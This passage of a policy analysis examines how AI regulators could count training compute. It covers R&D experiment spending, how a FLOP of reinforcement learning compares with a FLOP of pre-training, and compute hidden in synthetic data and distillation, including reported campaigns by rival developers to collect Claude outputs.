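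Denain and Wu hoped that more companies would go public and disclose their spending. Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile for investors, puts the third quarter alone at $9.9 billion. These totals combine research with the cost of serving customers, so they don't show what share went to final training runs.

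Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. The total of $6.8 billion is plausible given the filing, in which Anthropic recorded $4.4 billion for the first nine months of the year. That leaves $2.4 billion for the fourth quarter, which falls between $2.0 billion in the third quarter and roughly $3.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The $3.3 billion is what remains after subtracting the second-quarter figure of $5.6 billion reported by Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

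R&D took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, 79% of MiniMax's in the first three quarters of that year, and 95% of Z.ai's in the first half. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI's share fell from about 74% in 2024 to roughly half in 2025. But OpenAI's total computing capacity more than quadrupled that year, so its research compute probably still grew about threefold.

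Anthropic has also published a breakdown of its R&D compute for one week in July 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers regularly report how they allocate compute. Safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute that week and AI-driven research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). At that share, exempting safety research from a wide count would change Anthropic's total very little. But one week chosen by the company is limited evidence, and the safety share depends on how Anthropic classifies its projects.

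### Shares of money and shares of operations

Denain and Wu expect research to get fewer FLOP per dollar than a final training run, so a tenth of the money would not buy a tenth of the operations. Developers tune the final run to keep its chips busy most of the time, while experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs.

Suppose a company spends $100 million on R&D compute at one price per chip-hour, with $10 million of it on final runs. The final runs reach 30% utilisation and everything else reaches 10%. The operations are then in proportion to spending times utilisation:

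- Final runs: 10 × 0.30 = 3
- Everything else: 90 × 0.10 = 9

Final runs account for 3 parts in 12, or 25% of the operations. The 30% and 10% figures are only illustrative, and reinforcement learning lowers the final runs' share. If half the final-run money went on reinforcement learning at 5% utilisation, final runs would account for 1.75 parts in 10.75, or 16%.

In this example, a regulator replacing a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP on final runs with an equivalent one on all R&D compute would therefore have to multiply it by four to six. Multiplying by ten, based on the spending figures, would exempt developers that the old threshold covered. A threshold set in terms of spending would not need this conversion.

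### What the experiments find out

Researchers use hyperparameter sweeps and comparisons of data sets to answer narrow questions, such as which learning rate gives the lowest loss. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so a model with a thirtieth of the parameters, trained on a thirtieth of the tokens, takes 1/900 of the compute of the large run. Ninety such trials use a tenth as much compute as the large run. If the best setting lets the large run reach the same loss with 20% less compute, the trials save twice as much compute as they use. Later runs get the saving without new trials.

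A result from small runs is useful only if it holds at full size, and sometimes it doesn't. The best learning rate, for example, usually changes as a model grows, so developers measure it at several sizes and extend the trend. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues used this method to study how to divide compute between model size and training text, and concluded that a developer with more compute should put most of it into a larger model. Two years later, the DeepMind study of more than 400 models found that size and text should grow in equal proportion. DeepMind had already trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Following the new rule, it trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The two runs used similar amounts of compute, about 5 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher and 6 × 10²³ for Chinchilla, but Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests.

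Experiments that a final-run count leaves out thus made it possible to train a clearly stronger model with almost the same final-run compute. DeepMind published the result, so it fits Erben and colleagues' view that abandoned branches benefit the whole field.

Failed experiments can be useful too, if they stop a developer from starting a large run with a bad design. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, an interview with an Anthropic researcher, describes the purpose of experiments as reducing uncertainty before the company commits compute to its big runs. A run that crashes because of a software fault may teach nobody anything, but its compute counts just as much toward the research total. Research FLOP are therefore a cruder guide to capability than training FLOP.

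MiniMax and Z.ai, which are behind the frontier, spend much more on experiments than on final runs, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. Copying what works for other developers evidently doesn't replace a company's own trials, although the spending doesn't prove that the trials were worth it.

### Whether a shortage of chips would slow research

Compute can help research without being what limits it. If good ideas are scarce, extra chips will be used to run poor experiments. But if researchers, human or AI, have more ideas than they have chips to test them, adding researchers will only lengthen the wait. Research compute would then be a good place for regulators to intervene, especially once AI systems supply most of the ideas.

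Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure which case is closer to the truth by estimating the elasticity of substitution, or how readily a company swaps one input for another when prices change. If researchers became half as expensive relative to compute, a company with an elasticity of 2.58 would use six times as much labour per unit of compute. A company with an elasticity of zero would keep the same mix, because neither input is useful without the other.

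They had 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Treating research compute itself as the input, they found an elasticity of 2.58, so more or better thinking could make up for a lack of chips. Their other model assumes that experiments must grow along with the largest models:

**near-frontier experiments ∝ research compute ÷ training compute**

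In this model, a company whose training runs and research budget both grow tenfold can run only as many experiments as before. The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

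The two results conflict, and the data can't settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most companies, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu later estimated that OpenAI's other R&D compute cost about nine times as much as its final runs. A wrong ratio doesn't bias either elasticity estimate if it is off by the same factor for every company and year. If the true ratio changed over the decade, it would bias both, especially the second, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never varied.

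Other evidence on whether progress needs full-scale experiments is just as divided. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet algorithms kept improving, which is evidence against that need. But the leading companies raised their research budgets as their runs grew, so each may have kept running as many experiments as before. Barnett estimated that about half of the 36 innovations in his catalogue would have been possible even if each had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019. But he also found that the compute used to develop the more demanding innovations doubled every year.

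*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review of this research, calls the evidence mixed and says it is unclear whether experiments have to grow with frontier runs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) does not model limits on experimental compute.

A middle position assumes that both inputs help and neither is indispensable. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this equation:

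**software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45**

Under the equation, progress becomes 3.5 times as fast with ten times the labour and 2.8 times as fast with ten times the chips, if the other input stays fixed. METR had attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have expanded its R&D compute as AI made its researchers more productive, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share to less than half. He thinks this favours rules that restrict R&D compute. The equation only partly supports him, because a cap on chips would slow research but progress would still speed up as AI added labour.

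### When models choose the experiments

How much a cap would slow research also depends on how well researchers use the chips they have. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal* with eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent ran them, so the results reflect its choice of experiments rather than its programming skill. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute. Models' efficiency on these tasks has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

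If that result held across a whole research programme, a company would learn as much from $1 billion of experiments chosen by the model as from $2.3 billion chosen by the experts. A fixed limit on R&D compute would then quickly become less effective. But the study covered only eight tasks, and the experts recruited for it may have known its problems less well than a company's researchers know their own. The model also still had to run some experiments, so the result doesn't show that thinking can replace them entirely.

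Using models this way also takes compute. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That is almost $600,000 over 240 working days, though running the models costs OpenAI less than it charges customers. The company estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% in writing the code that serves models to users.

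This spending blurs the line between research compute and inference compute. An agent that monitors a training run for faults runs only inference, but it does work that researchers used to do. A company's R&D compute can therefore rise because the company runs more experiments or because it has replaced some staff labour with AI. In Tadepalli's equation, the first belongs under compute and the second under labour, but a single R&D total combines them.

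### Postponing only the large run

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues, so the delay tests what happens when a developer holds back little besides its largest run.

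In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay to pre-training would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, around 6% of the delay. An effect this small implies an assumption that most progress doesn't depend on the run starting on time. Small experiments and post-training could carry on, the run could start later with better methods, or a rival that hasn't paused could get there first. Larsen and colleagues, from the same group, think that post-training existing models may be enough to automate AI research. If they are right, delaying pre-training would probably achieve little.

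Using the chips set aside for the run on experiments could even speed up the research. Suppose the run would have taken a fifth of Anthropic's R&D compute. Giving that fifth to experiments would increase their compute by a quarter. By Tadepalli's equation, research would then go about 11% faster, gaining four days over the six weeks.

The forecast would be far too low if the new model were itself the main source of faster research, because every later advance that depended on it would arrive up to six weeks late. Amodei also announced an experiment that would directly delay any such speedup, in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The time this adds depends on how much better the new model is at research than the one Anthropic's staff already have.

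## How much capability reinforcement learning adds per unit of compute

The EU and the three US states count a FLOP of reinforcement learning the same as a FLOP of pre-training, but in the first reasoning models, the reinforcement learning FLOP added far more capability. That advantage shrinks as developers use more reinforcement learning, and it depends on the model they start from, so no single conversion rate between the two would suit every model.

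### Where the operations go

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. In each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, writing up to 14,336 tokens per attempt. A program scored each attempt 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The training program then compared each score with the average for the same problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so a right attempt is 0.75 above average and a wrong one is 0.25 below. The update made the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely.

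If every attempt runs to full length, the step covers 11 million tokens. Generating them takes 2 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10⁷) = 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the update takes three times as much. Together they use 8 FLOP per token for each parameter of the model in training. Checking a number against an answer key adds almost nothing, but a reward model can add a lot. A reward model the same size as the model in training adds 2 FLOP to those 8, and one ten times as large adds 20. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) therefore treats scoring as part of a fixed budget that also covers the attempts, the updates and the size of the model.

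Generation is only a quarter of the operations but can take most of the time. To write one token, a chip must read the model's parameters from memory, and it does only 2 FLOP with each. An H100 could do about 600 FLOP in the time it takes to read one 16-bit parameter. Running 300 attempts in parallel would in principle use the chip's full computing capacity, but each attempt needs memory for its own earlier tokens, and short attempts finish long before long ones. The update avoids this problem because the chip can process all the tokens of a finished attempt at once.

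Khatri and colleagues reduced the time chips sat idle by letting some generate continuously while others updated the model. The model reached about the same final score in fewer chip-hours. Much of that gain came from less idle time, so the return per chip-hour improved much more than the return per FLOP. Most published results on reinforcement learning use chip-hours, which makes them hard to apply to a law that counts FLOP.

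### The first reasoning models

OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and its reasoning model o1-high scored 77%. On the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, they scored 50% and 95%. Epoch AI guesses that o1's reasoning training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. The claim that o1 was built on GPT-4o is also a guess. Under the 2020 scaling law, 10% more pre-training compute would have lowered the loss by about half a percent, which would hardly have changed either score. But o1-high also writes much longer answers than GPT-4o, so the gains are not due to the reasoning training alone.

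The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying only reinforcement learning to a pre-trained model. In 8,000 training steps, its score on AIME 2024, a school mathematics contest, rose from about 10% to 71%. Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning used a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Khatri and colleagues cite DeepSeek's figure of 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of the chip-hours used for pre-training.

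The two figures can't both be right, because doing 20% as many operations in 3.75% of the chip-hours would have required more than five times the utilisation of pre-training. Even if pre-training ran at only 20% of peak speed, reinforcement learning would have had to exceed the peak. The true share of FLOP was probably below 3.75%, since generation lowers utilisation. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about 20% for the post-training of DeepSeek's R1, which is doubtful for the same reason.

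Preference tuning of Tülu 405B took even less compute, about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP against 4 × 10²⁵ for the base model. Erben and colleagues calculated the tuning figure from an estimated 150 million tokens. They report that the average score rose from 58.2 to 61.2, but don't say which size of Tülu model was tested. Preference tuning also isn't quite reinforcement learning, because the model learns from a fixed set of answers and doesn't generate new ones as it trains. The case mainly shows that a tiny amount of post-training can produce a measurable gain.

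### Why so little training could do so much

These gains are surprising because reinforcement learning extracts very little information from each operation. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit about a whole attempt, and generating and learning from a 10,000-token attempt takes 80,000 FLOP per parameter. Pre-training provides a correct answer at every token, so if each answer gives about one bit, the same compute yields about 13,000 bits. For tasks that run to a million tokens, pre-training yields over a million times as much information from the same compute. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, makes this argument.

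A few bits can be very valuable if the model already has most of the ability and only needs to use it more reliably. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The average number of distinct strategies it used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. After training, only about 13% of its answers used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 attempts at the same question.

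*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a more mixed effect in chess. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it also raised the probability of correct moves that the model had given less than a 5% chance, and it reinforced some wrong moves.

The capability that reinforcement learning adds depends on how many attempts the model gets. In most of Cheng and colleagues' comparisons, the trained model was right more often on its first attempt but solved fewer problems than the original model when both had 1,024 attempts. But on BoxNet, a task at which the original model rarely succeeded, training raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts. Someone who can check the answers and keep trying may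 gain less from reinforcement learning than first-attempt scores suggest.

The gains can also be narrow. Training on the same mathematics problems improved both Qwen and Google's Gemma at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. A regulator worried about biology would learn little from how many FLOP a developer used for training on mathematics problems.

### How large reinforcement learning has become

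In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. If reasoning training started at 4% of pre-training compute, growth at that rate would make the two equal in about six months. Khatri and colleagues report that reasoning compute increased more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and by a similar amount from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4.

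Composer 1.5, a model from the coding-software company Cursor, is the clearest case of reinforcement learning using more compute than the base model's pre-training. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor disclosed this. The article's conclusion that post-training now exceeds pre-training at frontier laboratories in general is too broad, because one of its other examples, DeepSeek's R1, used far more compute for pre-training than for post-training.

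| Model | Reinforcement learning relative to pre-training | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| o1-high | Under 10% | Epoch AI's guess |
| R1-Zero | 3.75% of chip-hours | DeepSeek's figure |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | Almost 9% of chip-hours, under 0.5% of FLOP | Published records |
| Composer 1.5 | Over 100% | Cursor's statement |

Developers of the leading 2026 models keep secret what share of their compute they use for reinforcement learning. Chip industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in January that the laboratories were "laser focused" on scaling compute for reinforcement learning.

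Anthropic has given an upper limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, mentioned earlier, for most of its 2026 Claude models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports co-founder Sam McCandlish's clarification that this limit includes post-training and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning could still be most of those models' total compute or a small part of it.

### Whether returns flatten

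Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours to find out how scores rise with reinforcement learning compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

**score = starting score + possible gain ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)**

C is the compute used so far, M is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For their best method, B was about 2, so the model makes 80% of the possible gain by twice M, 94% by four times M and 98% by eight times M. Going from four to eight times M adds less than a fortieth as much per chip-hour as going from zero to M.

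The curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run on the 8-billion-parameter model closely predicted the next 50,000. Its ceiling was a success rate of about 61% on held-out problems. Other methods had lower ceilings, and some of the differences had little to do with compute. In one comparison, computing the model's last layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

Other researchers fit a straight line, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Meta reported this pattern in the training scores of its model Muse Spark. Cheng and colleagues fitted both shapes to the first 200 steps of two runs and could barely tell them apart. They then continued the runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that added programming problems levelled off.

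Returns per FLOP fall on either curve, and the dispute is over whether progress eventually stops. If going from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP adds ten points, then on the straight line, going from 10²³ to 10²⁴ adds another ten but takes ten times as many operations.

A performance ceiling in one training run is weak evidence that reinforcement learning as a whole will stop working. Khatri and colleagues kept the model fixed and reused about 53,000 problems. When they let the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, its performance improved more slowly at first but ended higher. Developers can also add new kinds of tasks, though building them takes time.

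### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had usually trained each whole-numbered GPT model with about 100 times as much compute as the last. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, yet did better at tasks such as coding and search. The estimate covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total R&D compute probably rose, since its projected spending went from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

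According to Epoch AI, reasoning training let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of older post-training performs about as well as one with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of reasoning training. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

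OpenAI could in theory have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But each attempt takes more compute on a larger model, and OpenAI would have needed more experiments and training tasks than it had. Anthropic's models were also ahead at coding, so OpenAI had little time.

Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. It thought GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because once reinforcement learning was no longer a small part of the total, further growth would require more compute overall. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models without publishing their training compute, so the forecast remains untested.

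The Claude models are a partial test of the wider prediction that leading models would return to the old growth in training compute, and so far that growth has not clearly returned. Epoch AI's estimates of the number of chips and days used to train GPT-4.5 imply about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the middle of their ranges, assuming 30% utilisation, or just under 10²⁶ at the low end. Anthropic says most Claude models of 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so most probably used less than GPT-4.5, including some that McCandlish says advanced the frontier. He attributes much of the recent improvement to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The largest models may be exceptions, as a commenter replying to backslashN thinks Anthropic's Mythos and Fable could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

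### What one FLOP should weigh

Epoch AI's article on GPT-5 says that tripling post-training compute had become at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. When pre-training was 100 times larger, tripling it took 100 times as many extra FLOP for the same benefit. If the two stages were the same size, the same rule would give their FLOP equal value. Treating the two triplings as exactly equal gives:

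**weight of a reinforcement learning FLOP ≈ pre-training compute ÷ reinforcement learning compute**

Under this rule, capability depends on the product of pre-training and post-training compute. Three invented models show how the sum of the two can fail to reflect capability. The last column gives the total compute a developer would need to match each model with the old mix of 99% pre-training and 1% post-training.

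| Pre-training (FLOP) | Reinforcement learning (FLOP) | Plain sum | Equivalent total at the old mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁵ |

The third model is far below the EU threshold but stronger than the first. The rule is only an approximation and can't hold for very small amounts of either kind of training.

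Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's policy writers conclude that simply adding up compute across training stages may become a steadily worse guide to capability. Reinforcement learning accounts for a growing share of the total, and the capability it adds per FLOP varies with the method and the tasks. Developers may also divide their compute between stages very differently.

The opposite reading is that the sum will recover. The third model can beat the first only because the first developer used so little reinforcement learning. Once every leading developer has taken the cheap gains, a better model will need more of both kinds of training, and the total will rise with capability again. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, expected something similar. Pre-training was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up to log-linear returns", he wrote, in a post quoted in Transformer's *Where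 have the really big AI models gone?*

There is an economic reason to expect some recovery. A developer that can move chips freely between pretraining and reinforcement learning will do so until the last dollar adds the same capability in each. The two stages would then have equal weight per dollar but not per FLOP, because low utilisation makes reinforcement learning operations more expensive. At the middle of the utilisation ranges that Epoch AI assumes, a FLOP of reinforcement learning costs twice as much, so at the margin it should add about twice the capability. Adding the FLOPs of both stages without weighting them would therefore be wrong by a modest factor instead of a hundredfold. But this assumes that developers have enough good tasks to train on, which OpenAI apparently lacked for GPT-5.

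Even a weight of two would fail for some models, because the value of reinforcement learning depends on the base model. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each problem. If its chance of success is 1%, all 16 will fail on 85% of the problems, and the model will learn nothing from those problems because every attempt gets the same score. If its chance is 30%, this happens on fewer than 1% of problems, so the stronger model learns more from the same number of operations.

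Shen and colleagues measured this dependence by pre-training chess models of different sizes for different lengths of time and then applying reinforcement learning to 36 combinations. Their results fit this equation:

**score = level set by pre-training loss + slope × log₁₀(reinforcement learning compute ÷ reference amount)**

The reference amount is fixed at 10²⁰ FLOP. A lower pre-training loss raised the level, so the model scored higher, and more pre-training tokens made the slope steeper, so it improved faster. The best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose with the budget, from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter model. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same dependence on pre-training. These models are far smaller than frontier models, so the percentages may not apply at frontier scale.

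Khatri and colleagues saw a similar effect at a larger scale. A Llama 4 model with 17 billion active parameters outperformed their 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) adds that the result depends on how well the chosen problems suit the base model, as well as on total compute.

The dependence on the base model matters most when one company trains another's model. Suppose a company downloads an open model and improves it as much as DeepSeek improved the base of R1-Zero, with the same share of compute. The company would use less than 4% as much compute as the original training did. The European Commission treats a company as the provider of a modified model only if that figure is above a third, so this company would fall far short, even if its model's score rose from 10% to 71%. If reinforcement learning compute counted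 double, the figure would still be less than 8%. To reach a third, the weight would have to be about nine or more, which would greatly overstate the compute behind a model like Composer 1.5. Reporting reinforcement learning compute separately from the original training compute, together with the base model's name, would let a regulator spot such cases without choosing a weight.

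## Whether synthetic data and distillation hide compute

A small model that learns from a larger one can be much more capable than its own training compute suggests. The teacher can write text for the student to train on, or it can supply its probabilities for each next token. The student learns more per token from the probabilities, because they show which other tokens would have been nearly as good, while ordinary text shows only which token came next.

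Synthetic text can also be easier to learn from than text people wrote for each other. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a small Microsoft model that relied heavily on synthetic data in pre-training, explains that synthetic text can present a subject in manageable steps. Such text also resembles the answers the finished model will have to give.

### The three costs

The compute behind a student goes into training the teacher, running the teacher for the student's benefit, and training the student:

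**total ≈ 6 × teacher parameters × teacher's training tokens + 2 × teacher parameters × tokens it processes for the student + 6 × student parameters × student's training tokens**

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) uses this kind of sum and leaves out the terms that don't apply, such as the compute used to train the teacher when a suitable one already exists.

Suppose a teacher model with 300 billion parameters and a student model with 15 billion are each trained on 20 trillion tokens. The teacher could generate 1 trillion of the student's tokens, or output its probabilities for all 20 trillion.

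| Cost (FLOP) | Teacher writes 1 trillion tokens | Teacher gives probabilities for 20 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Running the teacher | 6 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Training the student | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| **Total** | **3.8 × 10²⁵** | **5.0 × 10²⁵** |

Either way, the student's own training is less than 5% of the total.

Running a teacher to get probabilities for every token takes more compute than training the student if the teacher is more than three times the student's size. The Commission's annex does not mention these probabilities. If they count as private synthetic data, this student's EU total is 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the threshold. If the teacher only writes text, the total is 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far below it.

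Developers can avoid much of this compute. Meta's Behemoth has 288 billion active parameters, and Maverick, the mid-sized Llama 4 model that learned from it, has 17 billion. Running Behemoth on a token therefore takes more than five times as much compute as training Maverick on it. But Epoch AI notes that Meta "codistilled" Maverick, meaning the student learned while the teacher was still training. The teacher's training requires forward passes anyway, and the student can use the probabilities they produce. The Commission counts forward passes that produce private data but not those that train a teacher, so it is unclear whether shared passes belong in the student's total.

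*Distillation Scaling Laws* also finds that when a developer has to train the teacher too, the student should get a larger share of the compute as the budget grows. Counting only the student's training compute would then miss a smaller share of the total in larger projects. This shift matters less for a company that makes many students from one teacher, because it can spread the compute used to train a very large teacher across all of them.

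### What developers use to generate data

Epoch AI puts the compute for generating phi-4's synthetic data at about 25% of the model's pre-training budget, and calls this a relatively extreme case. Counting it would raise the total by a quarter, or by a third if the 25% is a share of pre-training and data generation combined. Either increase is about the size of the error the EU allows in any compute estimate. The 25% excludes the training of GPT-4o, the stronger OpenAI model that wrote the data. For text, then, leaving out data generation usually understates compute by much less than leaving out the training of the model that generated the data.

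Generating and filtering data for Olmo 3 took about five times as many chip-hours as the main pre-training run of the 32-billion-parameter model, though the ratio in FLOP must be much lower.

Some generated material takes little compute but strongly affects what a model learns. For Kimi K2, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had models create environments for post-training, including tools, tasks and scoring rules. If a model with 30 billion active parameters writes an environment in 20,000 tokens, that takes 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. A 10,000-token attempt in that environment by a model of the same size takes twice as much, including the training update. Reinforcement learning may involve hundreds of attempts, so including the compute used to write the environment would barely change a regulator's total.

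Developers also use models to select data. A filter with 1 billion parameters that reads 50 trillion tokens uses 10²³ FLOP, or 1% of the EU threshold. The Commission doesn't list filtering among its examples, but its general rule would cover it.

### How close students come to their teachers

DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, Google's BERT, with 40% fewer parameters. According to Epoch AI, training it took only 3% as much compute as training BERT. Counting only DistilBERT's own training would therefore have missed nearly all the compute used to produce it. But both models are tiny by today's standards, and the 97% figure is a benchmark average, which can hide the loss of particular skills.

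Small models can gain a narrow skill with little compute. Erben and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues (2023) on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Fine-tuning on synthetic data raised the score of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 45% to 68%, using about 2% as much compute as its original training. A model with 125 million parameters reached 63%. Previously, reaching 80% had taken a model with about 34 billion parameters. But Erben and colleagues add that small models seem to lack the flexibility to reason across different subjects. A student model may therefore match a much larger model on the skill its developer chose and fall well short on others.

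A student model can exceed its teacher's usual performance. If a teacher has a 20% chance of solving each problem in a set and makes 16 attempts at each, it will solve about 97% of the problems at least once. If a program can identify the right answers, the student can train on correct solutions to almost the whole set. This requires running the teacher 16 times per problem, and it works only where answers are easy to check.

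### Learning from a competitor's model

The teacher model may belong to another company. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, mostly on agentic coding and tool use, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also said DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, as a reward model would, and write out the reasoning behind finished answers.

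Anthropic traced the accounts through network addresses, request records and, in some cases, information from other companies. It caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

OpenAI made a similar accusation about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Just Security, a law and policy journal, concludes from these disclosures that China's apparent efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone.

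Even 13 million exchanges took little compute to produce. If each had 10,000 tokens and the Claude model had 200 billion active parameters (Anthropic has published neither figure), they took about 5 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.5% of the EU threshold. Counting that compute would hardly change the total for MiniMax's model. Most of the compute that made the answers valuable had gone into training Claude.

How much these exchanges improved the Chinese models is unknown. Anthropic says that its rivals' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, but it has not published a measurement of the gain. It also competes with these companies and supports export controls on them. The number of exchanges is a poor guide to the gain, since a small amount of well-chosen data can matter. At 1,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to 150 million tokens, as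 many as Erben and colleagues estimate for the preference tuning of Tülu 405B.

Spending records are also inconclusive. A company that learns from a stronger model should need fewer experiments of its own, so final runs should take a larger share of its R&D compute. Denain and Wu found this pattern at MiniMax but not at Z.ai, and they think three companies are too few to draw a conclusion.

### Whether a student's total should include its teacher

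In the example where the teacher writes text, the European Commission would count 6 × 10²³ FLOP of the teacher's compute, because Recital 111 names synthetic data. It would exempt the teacher's training, which took 60 times as much compute.

The Commission's exemption applies even if the teacher "coincides with" the model in question. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If it continues training the same weights with another 9 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.8 × 10²⁵, above the EU threshold. If the first model is instead used to generate data for a new copy that starts from random weights, the developer apparently needs to count only the second 9 × 10²⁴ and the compute used to generate the data. This is a wasteful way to avoid the threshold, because the new copy has to learn everything again.

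Erben and colleagues leave out the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data because they see this work as closer to building a data set than to training. They add that auditors struggle to tell whether a data set contains synthetic text, let alone which model wrote it. Denain and Wu give the example of Z.ai's GLM-5, which often identifies itself as Claude. This could mean that Z.ai trained it on Claude's answers, or only that the web now contains a lot of text by Claude.

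They also make a weaker objection, that nobody can work out the compute from the finished data set because a developer might generate 10 candidates for each example it keeps, or 100. But the developer can record how many tokens it generated, which is enough to apply the Commission's rule of counting discarded samples.

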